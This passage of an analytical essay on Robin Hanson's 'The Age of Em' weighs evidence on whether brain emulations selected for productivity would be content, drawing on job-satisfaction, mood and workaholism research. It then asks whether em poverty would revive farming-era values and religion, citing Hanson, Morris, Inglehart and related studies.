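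- A small country such as Panama or Liberia might allow scanning in return for corporate money. International pressure would probably keep the minimum age from falling much below 16 at first.
- Companies might go where governments barely enforce the law, and the most successful ems could then come from disadvantaged children.

Bayesian Investor gives most of these scenarios roughly even odds and considers the last less likely. These are guesses, but they show that a child's family or country could matter as much as talent. A clan founded by a billionaire's daughter and one founded by a boy from a country without a working government might be equally productive but have very different attitudes to authority.

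### Evidence that would narrow the range

Researchers could learn a good deal about the likely number of clans before any ems exist. Organizations that test the same people for many jobs could show how often the top candidates for one job are also among the best for others, and whether this changes among the very best. That would help researchers estimate how many kinds of work one clan could do. Researchers could also ask outstanding people in many fields whether they would accept a destructive scan, and on what terms, and compare the personalities of those who said yes and no. Answers to such an unfamiliar question might not predict what people would do, but a large difference in personality would still be worth knowing about.

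Once ems existed, anyone with access to payroll records could calculate the effective number of clans directly. The rate at which newly scanned people displaced established clans would be just as useful to know. If this happened every few weeks, employers would still be finding better people, and the em population's character could keep changing. If it almost never happened, either the best people would already have been found or the established clans would have become too entrenched for better ones to replace. Trials that hid each candidate's clan from the employer could show which explanation was right.

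## Whether ems chosen for productivity would be content

Hanson predicts that most ems would be workaholics who love their jobs and work perhaps twelve hours of each day they experience. In the book's chapter summaries, he judges the em world partly by how many ems would find their lives worth living. He expects it to do well on this measure "as productive people are happier."

Twelve hours a day comes to 84 hours a week, or 72 with a day off. Men in some Western countries worked 68 to 75 hours a week in the early nineteenth century, so people can keep up the 72-hour schedule for years, though not necessarily happily. Hours fell as these countries grew richer, which suggests that many workers had wanted more time off than they could afford.

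Hanson has other reasons to expect ems to be content. They would remember agreeing to the purpose they were made for, and their co-workers would earn about as little as they would. Comfort would cost almost nothing in virtual reality, and thousands of copies could remember the same holiday.

### Different kinds of contentment

A person can be satisfied with a job without enjoying most of the hours spent doing it. Psychologists use "job satisfaction" for a person's overall judgment of how the job is going, and "affect" or "mood" for how they feel during a particular day or week. *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?* (Bellet, De Neve and Ward, 2022) attributes the inconsistent results of research on happy workers partly to researchers using "happiness" for both. Job satisfaction also differs from life satisfaction. *Happy work, happy life?* (Wiese, Dormann and colleagues,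 2025) treats them as separate things that influence each other over time.

An em might agree to make copies of itself out of loyalty to its clan, even if it took little pleasure in its life. And a cheerful em might still have a poor life, if a good life also requires freedom, variety or children.

Copying makes the difference between satisfaction and mood much larger, because an em would remember only a small part of what its copies lived through. The average mood across all the copies of one em is

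average mood = w × (mood at work) + (1 − w) × (mood at leisure)

where w is the share of their total running time that the copies spend working. For Hanson's plumber, who remembers a life of leisure, w is above 0.99. The plumber could honestly report a relaxed and satisfying life, but the average mood would be almost exactly that of someone fixing pipes. Bellet and colleagues note that work is one of the unhappiest things people in the United States and Britain do in their daily lives. Remembered holidays might put the copies in a better mood for work, but most of their hours would be happy only if they enjoyed the work itself.

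### Are better workers more satisfied?

Judge, Thoresen and colleagues (2001), in *The Job Satisfaction-Job Performance Relationship*, combined 312 samples covering 54,417 workers. The average correlation between job satisfaction and performance was 0.18. This understates the real relationship, because both measures are unreliable. Two supervisors often rate the same worker differently, for example. The usual correction divides the raw correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which here averaged 0.74 and 0.52:

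0.18 ÷ √(0.74 × 0.52) ≈ 0.29

Judge and colleagues corrected each study separately and found a correlation of 0.30 between job satisfaction and job performance. An earlier review had found a correlation of 0.23 between conscientiousness and performance, so satisfaction predicts performance at least as well as a trait that Hanson relies on heavily.

Most of the studies used supervisors' ratings, and a supervisor may rate cheerful workers highly just for being pleasant. This probably explains only a little of the correlation, since it was still 0.26 in studies that used objective records such as sales. The correlation was much higher, 0.52, in complex jobs. Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex, so that figure may apply better to ems, but it comes from only 24 samples, whose results varied widely.

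A correlation does not show whether satisfied people work better, whether good work makes people satisfied, or whether something else causes both. There is some evidence for each. Judge and colleagues found five studies that tested for effects in both directions; four suggested that performance affects satisfaction, and two suggested the reverse. Riketta's *The causal relation between job attitudes and performance* combined 16 studies that measured the same workers more than once. After controlling for earlier performance, workers whose job attitudes were one standard deviation better later performed only 0.06 standard deviations better. An appendix to *Specification of the 'Happy-Productive-Worker' thesis* (Gaucher et al., 2024) lists a study of 1,004 white-collar workers in the Italian postal service, in which job satisfaction and superiors' ratings had correlations over time of only 0.09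 and 0.13.

Self-esteem may raise both job satisfaction and performance. In one study that Judge and colleagues describe, a correlation of 0.27 between the two vanished when the researchers controlled for how much workers valued themselves as members of the organization. Krauss and Orth (2022) combined 30 samples totaling 53,112 participants and found that self-esteem and experiences at work, including satisfaction and success, affect each other over time.

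### Does a good mood raise output?

Experiments on mood give more support to the idea that happiness helps people work. In *Happiness and Productivity*, Oswald, Proto and Sgroi (2015) cheered up a randomly chosen group, with a comedy clip in some experiments and with snacks and drinks in another, then paid all participants for each sum they added correctly. The happier group was about 12 percent more productive. In a further study, people who had recently suffered a bereavement or a family illness were less productive, although the researchers could not assign these misfortunes at random.

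In an early version of their paper, Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2020) studied happiness in an actual job rather than during a few minutes of adding numbers. They emailed 1,793 sales workers at British Telecom's call centers every week for six months, asking them to click whichever of five faces showed how happy they had felt. A worker made about 3.5 percent more sales for each step up the scale. But busy weeks can bring both more sales and a worse mood, which would hide some of the effect of happiness.

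Bellet and colleagues got around this by using the weather. Rain, fog or snow near a call center made its workers less happy but should not have affected demand, because the calls came from all over the country. Comparing call centers in the same week, they estimated that one step up the scale raised sales by about 25 percent. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 5 to 45 percent, and they concede that the weather does not predict mood especially strongly.

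In the 2022 version, Bellet, De Neve and Ward also accounted for how much workers could see of the weather through the windows. They estimated that a one-point increase in happiness on a scale from 0 to 10 raised weekly sales by about 12 percent. Happier workers did not work longer, but they turned more of their calls into sales. The final version, published in *Management Science* in 2024, reaches the same conclusion.

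A similar study in the United States found the opposite. *Effect of mood and worker incentives on workplace productivity* (Coviello, Deserranno and colleagues, 2022) followed 2,720 workers in a retailer's nine call centers, using local rain and local sports results as sources of good and bad moods. Workers in a better mood answered fewer calls per hour and spent more time unavailable. This effect was strongest for workers on fixed pay and weaker for those who earned commissions. For workers who earned most of their pay from commissions, a better mood seemed to increase productivity.

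Coviello and colleagues think pay may explain the difference between the two studies, since about 70 percent of the British workers received a large performance bonus. The studies also measured different things, and a cheerful worker who chats with each customer may answer fewer calls but sell more.

Hanson expects ems to receive more performance pay than people do now, so the British result may be the better guide. But a spur that ends after an hour cannot spend a bonus, so it would respond to one only if it cared about its clan or the copy that continued.

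### How happy would selection make them?

If employers copied the 1,000 most productive people in the world, any trait that correlates with productivity at r should rise by about 5.2 × r standard deviations. The table gives the predicted rise in job satisfaction for several estimates of r.

| Estimate | Correlation | Expected satisfaction, in standard deviations above average | Share of people who would be less satisfied |
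|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and colleagues, uncorrected | 0.18 | 0.9 | 83% |
| Judge and colleagues, corrected | 0.30 | 1.6 | 94% |
| The same, only studies that followed workers over time | 0.23 | 1.2 | 88% |
| The same, only complex jobs | 0.52 | 2.7 | 99.7% |
| Italian postal workers, lower figure | 0.09 | 0.5 | 68% |

Any of these figures would make the typical em more satisfied than most people, but none of them is a safe prediction. Suppose people rate their satisfaction from 0 to 10, with an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 2. Someone 1.6 standard deviations above average would then score 10.2, which is above the maximum, so the relationship must flatten out somewhere.

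Whether ems chosen for productivity would be content depends largely on why satisfaction and performance go together. If cheerful or confident people tend to work well, then employers who copied the best workers would also copy their cheerfulness. If people are satisfied because good work earns them praise, promotion and high pay, much of that satisfaction could disappear when they became ems. The best accountant in a firm may enjoy being better than everyone else there. As an em, the same accountant would compete with others who were just as good, for a wage that barely covered the cost of hardware. Riketta's results suggest that this is a serious problem for Hanson's argument, because satisfaction only weakly predicted later performance.

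Judge and colleagues report that Mount, Harter, Barrick and Colbert found, in three samples, that job satisfaction was less closely related to performance among conscientious employees. Such people apparently keep working well even when they dislike the job. Hanson expects ems to be unusually conscientious, so employers might lose less productivity by making them unhappy.

### Enthusiasts and compulsive workers

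Hanson describes ems as workaholics, but researchers usually distinguish people who work long hours because they enjoy it from people who feel they must. A 2016 meta-analysis by Malissa Clark and colleagues found that workaholism was associated with burnout, stress and poorer physical and mental health. It was more common among perfectionists but had little relation to conscientiousness. A 2015 column in Fortune calls happy, well-adjusted workaholics "rather rare", though it describes people driven by achievement as less troubled than perfectionists.

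Working compulsively seems to do more harm than working long hours. Business Insider's *It turns out working around the clock won't kill you* describes a study of 763 employees who had a health screening. Long hours alone did not predict risk factors for problems such as heart disease, but a compulsive attitude to work did, however many hours the person worked. Employees who worked long hours but felt engaged with their jobs did not seem to suffer in the same way.

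An employer who looked only at output would not care whether he copied a compulsive workaholic or an enthusiastic one. Among humans, compulsive workers may eventually fall ill or burn out, which gives enthusiasts an advantage. But ems cannot get heart disease, and an operator could replace a burned-out em with a copy saved a year earlier. Emulation would therefore remove some of the reasons that driven, unhappy people are now worse employees. Employers would still prefer enthusiasts if enjoying the work made them better at it, but nobody has compared the two groups among the world's best performers.

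Some of the evidence about people who thrive on very long hours is also doubtful, because people exaggerate how much they work. Fortune (2011) reports an analysis by the sociologist John Robinson, who compared people's estimates of their working week with their time diaries. Those who claimed to work 70, 80 or more hours had logged fewer than 60 on average. The satisfaction of an executive who claims to work 80 hours may therefore be weak evidence of how an em would feel after working 84.

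Culture may matter too. Chatelaine describes a study from the *Journal of Happiness Studies* in which Americans who worked longer hours were happier, while Europeans who did so were less happy. People who like their jobs may choose to work more, so long hours did not necessarily make the Americans happier. Still, the difference suggests that long hours are easier to enjoy in a society that admires hard work, and Hanson expects em society to admire it.

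### How long ems would work

Running hardware at a given speed costs the same whether an em is working or relaxing. A human employer who pays by the hour will send workers home once another hour produces less than it costs. A clan that owned or rented hardware would instead want its members to keep working until another hour added nothing to their total output.

The economist John Pencavel's study of British munitions workers in the First World War suggests when longer hours stop raising output much. Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 a week and more slowly after that, and workers produced little more in 70 hours than in 56. If the same were true of ems, the most productive week would be around 56 to 70 hours, or eight to ten hours a day without a day off, and Hanson's twelve-hour days would waste effort.

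Munitions work was physically tiring, and ems in virtual offices might work longer before tiring. Babson Thought & Action also attributes the fall in productivity at long hours to fatigue. Employers could largely avoid this by replacing tired copies with rested ones. Fatigue would therefore give them a reason to allow leisure to ems who had to continue from day to day, such as managers who needed to remember their decisions. They would have much less reason to allow it to spurs, who would do most of the work.

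### Comfort, equality and holidays

Bellet and colleagues studied British Telecom's call centers, which range from glass towers to warehouses with almost no windows, and found that gloomy weather lowered workers' moods more when they could see it. An em's employer could provide a sunny view every day for almost nothing. But the study measured how people responded to changes in the weather, and people who saw only sunshine might soon stop noticing it.

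Commenters in *Superintelligence 18* disagreed about how much comfort would add to ems' happiness. One thought that freedom from hunger and illness would bring a fixed benefit, and that beautiful surroundings would add limited pleasure. Another expected ems who cared about their surroundings to lose out to ems who thought only about their jobs. A third replied that an office could be luxurious without being distracting, and quoted a saying that people need only "something to be enthusiastic about" to be happy.

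Equal pay might do more to keep ems content. Bellet and colleagues cite a field experiment by Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani in which unequal pay lowered morale and output. Hanson expects ems to earn nearly equal wages, and many would socialize mainly with a team created at the same time for the same purpose. But he also expects large differences in wealth, lifespan and speed. Faster ems would have higher status, and most bosses would be fast. An em might not envy a teammate's pay but could still resent a manager who runs much faster.

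The best reason to expect cheerful ems is that one vacation could benefit many copies. In *Book Review*, Alexander imagines using the plumber's method to copy an em who takes a vacation every day. If the vacation takes one day of running time and each of a thousand copies works for a day, a 0.1 percent rise in the copies' output makes up for that time. Oswald and colleagues raised output by 12 percent with much smaller treats. Even if the effect on a full day's work were only a hundredth as large, the vacation would be worthwhile. Its benefits also wouldn't wear off, because each new copy could start from the same happy morning.

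Employers would look for the most productive mood, which might not be the happiest one. They could save copies of the same em after a holiday, after praise and just before a deadline, then see which copy worked best. For some jobs, it might be the anxious one. Coviello and colleagues found that workers on fixed pay answered more calls when their mood was worse, and they suggest that a bad mood may make people less sociable or more cautious about uncertain outcomes.

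### Gratitude and consent

Hanson expects ems to be grateful for a life they agreed to. He also thinks that those with a right to veto copies would feel more strongly that their existence was their own.

Whether an em's consent is good evidence of its happiness depends on its alternatives. One commenter in *Superintelligence 18* thought that, in a low-wage em economy, people willing to let others experiment on their minds would be easy to find. If they would otherwise starve, a promise that nobody would leave them in "abject pain" might be enough. Their agreement would show that they preferred the experiment to starvation, but not that they expected to enjoy it.

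Another commenter thought the important question was whether people would make copies knowing that the copies would earn low wages. If many would, employers could choose among them for ability and would not need anyone with unusual attitudes. But employers might have to copy people who cared little about how their copies lived if very few others were willing. Consent would therefore be a better sign that ordinary people could accept em life if many people gave it.

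The timing of consent is also a problem, because an employer would ask an em who was rested and perhaps just back from a holiday. The copy doing the work might feel very differently ten hours later, but if it then ended, the original would never remember those feelings. A human who hates a job remembers hating it and may refuse to go back, but an em could keep agreeing to the same miserable day because it had never experienced the end of one. Clans could prevent this by questioning spurs before they ended, or by reviewing the recordings that Hanson expects ems to make of their lives. They would have a financial reason to do so if unhappy spurs worked badly, but much less reason if those spurs worked well.

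Hanson expects ems usually to have a right to suicide. Death could be painless, the clan would survive, and he thinks ems would worry little about losing one copy. An em who chose to continue would therefore give better evidence that it valued its life than a human who feared death or worried about leaving a family behind. But competition would favor clans whose members rarely gave up, including those who kept going from a sense of duty. An em's decision to continue would show that it did not want to stop, but it could still be unhappy.

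### Would efficient work be enjoyable?

Bostrom doubts that anyone can yet tell whether ems would be happy working all the time. According to *Superintelligence 18*, which summarizes his argument in *Superintelligence*, employers would probably select people who liked work, and ems would escape some present causes of unhappiness, such as injury. Against this, he considers how people feel about work now and whether happiness would still be useful. Happiness evolved because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but it might not help an em earn a wage.

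The British Telecom study suggests that whether ems chosen for productivity would be content depends on their jobs. Happier workers sold many more packages of several products and persuaded more customers to renew their contracts, but mood made almost no difference to routine orders. An employer would therefore have good reason to keep an em happy if its job involved persuading people, but little reason if it processed orders. Software would probably take over much of the routine work, which makes Hanson's forecast more plausible.

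But efficiency can also make a job less pleasant. When British Telecom's workers answered twice as many calls in a week, their happiness fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Over the whole study, the least happy of the five faces was the most common answer. At the American retailer, 70 percent of answers were "good" or "unstoppable". The surveys used different questions, and many workers did not answer them, so the two workforces may have differed less in happiness than these results suggest. Still, British Telecom, one of Britain's largest private employers, could evidently run a large sales operation with many unhappy people.

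An em who enjoyed its work might still not have a good life. Bostrom suggests that artificial minds might live much like slaves and that employers might select them for liking it. Their enjoyment would be real, so someone who thinks only pleasant experience matters would have little to object to, while someone who also values independence would object more strongly. Asking the ems how they feel could not settle that disagreement, because it is about what makes a life good.

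### What would settle the question

The most useful study before ems exist would follow the best performers in many occupations for several years. Researchers could ask them at random moments how they felt, record their hours in diaries, and find out whether they worked from enthusiasm or compulsion. If the best performers were no happier than merely good ones, Hanson's main argument would fail. If they were happier even before they succeeded, the argument would be much stronger, because an employer who copied them would be copying a happy temperament and not just satisfaction with success. Experiments could also vary mood and pay together to test whether performance pay explains why the two call center studies disagreed.

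Researchers could question working ems at random moments, including spurs about to end. They would have to count copies that an operator had already erased or replaced for being unhappy, or ems would seem happier than they were. The answers might not be reliable, because clans would want to protect their reputations. A better test would be to offer tired copies a real choice between finishing the job and retiring at a slow speed, with no penalty for the clan, and see how many kept working.

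## Whether poverty would bring back farming-era values and religion

Ems would probably find long hours easier to enjoy in a society that admired hard work. Hanson expects em societies to admire it. He thinks poverty made farmers value work, order, rank and religion, and that wealth has since let their descendants drop those values. He expects ems, being poor, to return to them, though not to farmers' values about sex. If he is right, even copies of a liberal atheist could come to hold values like those of farmers.

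Hanson's forecast that poverty would bring back farming-era values could be wrong for several reasons. Something other than wealth may have changed people's values. Even if wealth did change them, losing it may not change them back. Ems would also have little money but no hunger or illness, so their poverty may not affect their values as farmers' poverty did.

### How Hanson's explanation developed

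In October 2010 Hanson asked readers of his blog to compare foragers and farmers without first telling them which groups he was describing. In *Two Types of People*, he describes foragers as people who travel a lot, work short hours and talk openly about sex. He describes farmers as polite, clean and self-controlled, and says they think people should learn their place. The two groups sound like liberals and conservatives, but the resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks because Hanson chose which traits to list.

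Two days later he suggested that fear had turned foragers into farmers. In a post that appears in *Our Past*, he cites more than 175 experiments on "terror management", the theory that thoughts of death make people cling to their culture's norms. He thinks this fear could keep poor farmers obeying those norms even if nobody was conscious of it. The experiments now look less reliable. In Many Labs 4, a project published in 2022, 21 laboratories repeated a well-known experiment and found little sign of the effect.

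Fear of death is also an awkward basis for a forecast about ems, since Hanson expects them to worry much less about the end of any one copy, so threatening a single em might achieve little. Ems could have much more to fear from a threat to their whole clan, because employers could stop hiring all its copies after a scandal. Fear might therefore still make ems follow norms, but clans would do most of the enforcing and would care mainly about norms that protected their reputations.

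In 2017 Hanson put more weight on safety. He borrowed an idea from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argues that the weaker members of a forager band unite to stop anyone from ruling them. Hanson says that people who feel safe settle their affairs by talking in one large group, and tolerate play, dissent and eccentricity. They turn to their own allies and demand conformity when famine, violence or a would-be ruler threatens them. Hanson thinks the main difference between right and left is how much of a threat people need before they make this switch.

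This version makes ems harder to predict. Low wages and the danger of mind theft would make them more suspicious. But Hanson expects ems to be less neurotic than people today. In his theory, people who frighten less easily are slower to abandon the open discussion he associates with foragers. Good talkers also gain most from group discussion, and employers would probably copy many of them. But he notes that conservatives tend to be more conscientious, and he expects ems to be more conscientious too.

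In another post, Hanson distinguishes the specific rules of farming societies from a more general attitude behind them, that the world is harsh and people should change themselves to survive in it. The rules, such as chastity before marriage, helped farmers in their circumstances. Hanson observes that most conservatives simply support the rules they inherited. Ems copied from people who grew up in rich, liberal countries would have inherited few of these rules, so poverty might convince them that they had to adapt without leading them back to any particular custom or church.

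### Why sex would be different

Hanson explains the exception for sex in *Forager, Farmer Morals*, a post about the 1931 novel *The Good Earth*, which is set among Chinese farmers. Foragers mostly do wrong by harming the group, for example by bragging, refusing to share or attacking a companion. Farmers can also do wrong by giving in to temptations that will ruin them later, such as laziness, drugs, expensive food and prostitutes. Farming societies therefore needed more and stronger rules.

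Unlike sex among farmers, sex among ems could not spread disease or produce a child nobody could feed, though it might waste time. But an em could lose its living by breaking a promise, disobeying a boss or stealing, so Hanson expects strict attitudes to all three. He also expects ems to feel something like disgust at acts that risk mind theft or infection by a computer virus, much as farmers had strong feelings about purity.

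Hanson expects ems to revive a farmer value only where it would be useful to them, which makes some of his other predictions less secure. Farmers had practical reasons to care about marriage, since they passed land to their children and wanted to know which children were theirs. Ems would not reproduce this way, so Hanson's forecast that more ems would be married depends mainly on his claim that married people are more productive.

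### A test with language models

In 2026, Hanson tested the historical part of his theory for *Staying Like Foragers* by asking three language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods, and to classify each change as a move towards forager styles, towards farmer styles, or neither. Averaging over the models, he found that 89 percent of the classifiable changes since 1926 went towards forager styles, compared with 59 and 65 percent in the two centuries before that. Between 1400 and 1726 the share was 37 percent, so most of the classifiable changes in that period went towards farmer styles.

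This broadly fits a theory about wealth, because Western incomes grew fastest in the last century. But the older figures are imprecise. If a model classified all 100 changes in a period and each change was independent of the rest, chance alone would typically move the result by about five percentage points. A figure of 59 percent is nine points from an even split, which is less than twice that amount.

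The test may also be circular because the same models chose the changes and judged them. Hanson has written about foragers and farmers since 2010, and the models may have learned from his posts which changes he would count on each side. The models may also have listed the changes that historians discuss most, such as votes for women and the sexual revolution. Performance reviews and school rankings also spread, and Hanson considers them more farmer-like than farming itself, but they are easier to overlook. Historians could improve the test by choosing the changes and removing the dates. Raters who had never heard of the theory could then score each change separately for its effect on hierarchy, leisure, religion and so on.

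Even a perfect classification would not show that wealth caused the changes. In the same post, Hanson also lists better connections between places and more education as causes. Ems would live in dense, well-connected cities and be exceptionally able, so both causes could keep pushing them towards forager attitudes even as their incomes fell.

Hanson also blames weak cultural selection. He now thinks that our civilization will probably fall and that descendants of groups like the Amish and the Haredim, strict Christian and Jewish communities with large families, will build the next one. Farmer values would then return without anyone needing to convert, because the people who held them had outnumbered everyone else. Something similar could happen among ems if clans with these values won more work, whatever their members earned.

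### Morris's alternative

The historian Ian Morris agrees that values changed with farming and again with industry, but he explains the changes differently. *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) argues that each way of getting energy rewards certain values, and that societies with unsuitable values lose to their rivals. Foragers used about 20 megajoules per person per day, mostly for food and cooking. Farming societies reached 100 to 150, and rich industrial ones use around 500. Above about 40 megajoules, towns grew past 10,000 people and rulers appeared. A farming people who insisted on equality could not raise an army to match a neighboring kingdom's. Industrial societies do better if they educate everyone and let talented people rise.

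On this account, people in rich countries support democracy because it suits an industrial economy, not because they are relaxing into old habits. The history of violence favors Morris. He estimates that roughly 10 percent of foragers died violently, compared with about 5 percent of people in farming societies and 0.7 percent of people today. A return to forager habits should have made the world more violent, as some of Hanson's readers objected. Hanson replied that forager violence was "quite low". Forager violence is hard to measure because even at a rate of 10 percent, a band of a dozen people would have only about one killing every 25 years, and few anthropologists stay for as long as two years.

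Morris's theory does not clearly predict that poor ems would think like farmers. An em economy would use far more energy than today's, so if energy determined values directly, ems' values should differ from farmers' even more than ours do. If values instead follow whichever form of organization works best, ems would defer to their bosses only if deference made em firms more productive, not simply because wages were low.

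Critics of Morris doubt that farmers held their values freely. Morris reads the philosopher Christine Korsgaard and the classicist Richard Seaford as claiming that a small elite deceived everyone else for ten thousand years. He does not believe this, because peasants were shrewd and would have noticed. Alternatively, societies that taught their members to respect rank may have done better than others, whether or not those members benefited.

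This dispute matters for ems because their employers would have more control over them than any king had over peasants. Employers could choose which humans to emulate, what young ems experienced, and which saved version of an em to put to work. If elites created farmer values, employers might create similar ones even in well-paid ems. But if farmers accepted these values because they could see the benefits, ems would also need to see benefits before accepting them.

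### What surveys show about income and values

The World Values Survey provides Hanson's main evidence about present-day values. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel use it to place countries on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values and is largely about religion. The other runs from concern with survival to "self-expression", which includes tolerance and political participation. Rich countries tend toward secular and self-expression values.

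Hanson describes the same data with different axes. One runs from poor countries to rich ones, and the other separates countries such as the United States, which emphasize achievement and small families, from countries such as Russia, which emphasize the wider community. These axes show the effect of wealth but hide exceptions that matter for predicting religion. The United States is rich and fairly religious, whereas China is much poorer and much more secular. China's communist government has discouraged religion, so politics matters as well as income.

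Caplan objected that income and conservatism have almost no correlation. In his view, rich people and rich societies are more liberal on social questions but more conservative on economic ones. Hanson replied that he had just cited studies showing strong correlations between the wealth and culture of nations, and had explained what he meant by "conservatism". Both could be right, as a simple model shows:

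values = a + B × (society's average income) + W × (own income − society's average income)

Here a is a constant, B measures the effect of living in a richer society, and W measures the effect of being richer than one's neighbors. B can be large even if W is close to zero, and the two can have opposite signs. One of Hanson's readers pointed to the statistician Andrew Gelman's finding that richer American states are more liberal, although richer Americans are more conservative.

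Since almost all ems would be poor together, B is the relevant number, and Hanson's reply is good. But a small W counts against his explanation. If people conform because being poor makes it risky to offend their neighbors, the poor in any country should conform more than the rich. If the poor don't conform more, values probably spread through laws, schools and customs that affect everyone. A new em society would have to build those institutions before poverty had much effect. This might take generations as ems experience time, but at typical em speeds that could be only a month or two on the calendar.

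Caplan's description of the rich also suggests a different forecast. If poorer people are conservative about family and religion but want more redistribution, ems might be devout and want to tax the humans who own most of the capital. Ems with the values Hanson attributes to farmers, who envy less and accept hereditary elites, would be much less likely to challenge those humans' wealth.

### Poor but safe

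For most of history, poor people were also in danger, so it is hard to tell whether poverty or danger affected their values. In *Sacred and Secular* (2004), political scientists Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart emphasize danger, arguing that people who grow up under threat from hunger, disease or violence turn to religion for reassurance, and that secure people feel less need for it. Ems would have low wages, but they would never go hungry or fall ill, and most could restart from a recent backup after an accident.

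A few studies have separated the effects of money and danger on religion. Jeanet Bentzen's *Acts of God?* (2019) found that people became more religious after an earthquake struck nearby. Thomas Buser's *The Effect of Income on Religiousness* (2015) found that families who received more money from a cash transfer program in Ecuador went to church more often. Together, these results suggest that danger encourages religion more than low income does.

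Sudden losses of income may have a different effect from steady poverty. Daniel Chen, in *Club Goods and Group Identity* (2010), found that the Indonesian families hit hardest by the financial crisis of the late 1990s took up more Koran study. The effect was weaker where people could borrow money, which suggests that families turned to religious study partly to get help from fellow believers. An em could seek the same help from its clan, whose members would want to protect their shared reputation.

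How secure ems felt would depend partly on how far their wages exceeded their costs. Peter McCluskey, who blogs as Bayesian Investor and compared ems to rich people with high living expenses, argues in his *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* that most ems would be too comfortable to deserve charity on grounds of poverty. A commenter below the review, who appears to be Hanson, guesses that a typical em would earn about 10 percent more than subsistence.

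A comfortable em might still live in fear if losing its job meant its end. The alternative is to retire at a slower speed, which could be surprisingly cheap. Suppose an em works at a thousand times human speed and wants to retire at human speed. If c is what it costs to run the em for one year of its own experience while it works, retirement costs c per calendar year, or about 0.083c per month. If investments grow as fast as Hanson expects the economy to grow, doubling every month, they yield about 0.69 of their value per month (compounded continuously). The em therefore needs

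savings = 0.083c ÷ 0.69 ≈ 0.12c

An em who saved the whole 10 percent could reach this in about 14 months of its own experience. At a return of 5 percent a year, it would need 20c and about 200 years of work. So if Hanson is right about growth, most ems could soon survive losing their jobs, and threats to exclude them would frighten them less than they frightened farmers. If Caplan is right that growth would be much slower, ems would be far less secure. The calculation also assumes that ems could keep their surplus, but clans might take it to cover the cost of training.

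Ems would have things to fear besides poverty. A thief could steal a copy and torture it, and a revolution could wipe out every slow retiree. An em might also suspect that its world was a loyalty test. These fears could encourage religion whatever ems earned.

Norris and Inglehart's theory also poses a problem for Hanson because it concerns the conditions in which people grow up. An em made from an adult would remember the original's childhood, and so would all its later copies. Human populations change their values partly as new generations replace old ones, but a clan could keep making new copies from a scan of someone who grew up safe in a rich country. Religion would be more likely to return among ems scanned as children and raised in the em world.

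In *Giving Up on God* (2020), Inglehart reports that 43 of 49 countries became less religious between about 2007 and 2019, and he offers another explanation for religion's decline. He argues that religions had long supported rules about sex and gender that kept birth rates high, and that people dropped these rules once most children survived. Ems would have no birth rate to maintain, so this reason for religion would not return, however poor they became.

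### Would employers choose religious people?

Religion could also spread without anyone changing their mind, if religious people made better workers. Hanson cites findings that religious people tend to earn more, stay married longer, commit fewer crimes and be healthier and happier. Employers would therefore copy more of them, provided the reasons for these differences still applied to ems. Some reasons would not, such as smoking less and exercising more, because ems have no biological bodies. Hanson also expects ems to be more religious because they would be older, and people's faith tends to strengthen with age. This effect might be weaker in ems if approaching death is part of the cause.

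Hanson notes that religious people tend to view innovation less favorably, and that religious regions innovate less. He accepts that ems would be less religious if this effect mattered enough, but he expects innovation to be less important in the em economy than it is now.

Intelligence is a bigger difficulty. The psychologist Miron Zuckerman and colleagues combined 83 studies and found a correlation of −0.20 to −0.23 between intelligence and religious belief among students and other adults. Zuckerman told PsyPost that the evidence for a negative relation was very strong, but that the effect was small and predicted individuals poorly. According to *Meta-analyzing intelligence and religiosity associations* (2022), the relation runs in the same direction in most studies, but its strength varies considerably.

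A small correlation could still matter because employers would select so heavily. Suppose that an increase of one standard deviation in intelligence raises productivity by half a standard deviation, and that intelligence correlates with belief at −0.2. Then

correlation of belief with productivity = b − 0.5 × 0.2 = b − 0.1

where b is whatever religious people gain from other qualities, such as reliability. Unless b is above 0.1, employers would not favor believers at all. If employers copied the top 1,000 people in the world and b were 0.2, the average em would be about half a standard deviation more religious than the average human. If b were zero, the average em would be less religious by the same amount.

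Direct evidence about top performers is scarce and covers few occupations. In 1998 Edward Larson and Larry Witham surveyed members of the US National Academy of Sciences and found that only about 7 percent believed in a personal God. For scientists, that counts against Hanson's prediction about religion, but outstanding managers or salespeople could be quite different.

Whether ems would be religious also depends on why more intelligent people tend to be less religious. According to ZME Science, Zuckerman and colleagues offered three explanations in 2013: intelligent people may conform less, they may think more analytically, or intelligence may give them some of what others get from religion, such as self-control and a feeling of security. Clans could also give ems advice, discipline and close relationships, so ems might get less from religion.

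Religious practice may survive better than belief. In studies that measured both, intelligence correlated at −0.21 with belief but only −0.04 with religious behavior such as attending services. Selection for intelligence might therefore produce ems who attend services for the company but doubt the doctrine.

### Does religion make people more productive?

Employers could select religious people without knowing why they worked well. But a clan that wanted to convert its members would need to know whether religion itself raised their output. In *Randomizing Religion*, Bryan, Choi and Karlan (2018) tested this among extremely poor households in the Philippines. An evangelical Protestant organization offered a randomly chosen group 15 weekly half-hour sessions on Christian values and theology. The researchers compared 6,276 households six months after the course ended.

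People offered the course were more religious and earned more than the comparison group. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of a Christian Values Program on Poverty Alleviation* puts the gain at about $8.65 a month, or 9.2 percent. The group offered the course did not work significantly longer, so the researchers suggest that it may have made them more persevering. The course had no significant effect on life satisfaction, and people offered it rated their economic position relative to others lower than the comparison group did.

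Thirty months after the course, more of the participants were Protestant than in the comparison group, but their incomes were not measurably higher and their religious feeling was not measurably stronger. The income gain may therefore have depended on continued enthusiasm. This might not be a problem for ems, since an operator could save a copy of an em at its most enthusiastic and start every later copy from there.

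The gain might be much smaller for ems. Employers would already have chosen people with exceptional perseverance, and a course that helps a struggling household may do little for a world-class accountant. *Religiosity and Mental Wellbeing Among Members of Majority and Minority Religions*, a study of British households, also warns against generalizing from one kind of Christianity among poor Filipinos. Its results support a link between attending services and wellbeing, but after accounting for age and a few other factors, the researchers found no evidence that Christians had higher wellbeing than people without a religion.

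### Ritual, trust and doctrine

Hanson expects ems to have more group rituals than people in rich countries do now. Moving, singing or praying together shows people that they share feelings and can rely on one another. He thinks wealth and a taste for individuality have made these rituals rarer, and that ems would partly reverse the trend. Religions can also bind a group by imposing arbitrary rules about food or dress, because following inconvenient rules shows commitment.

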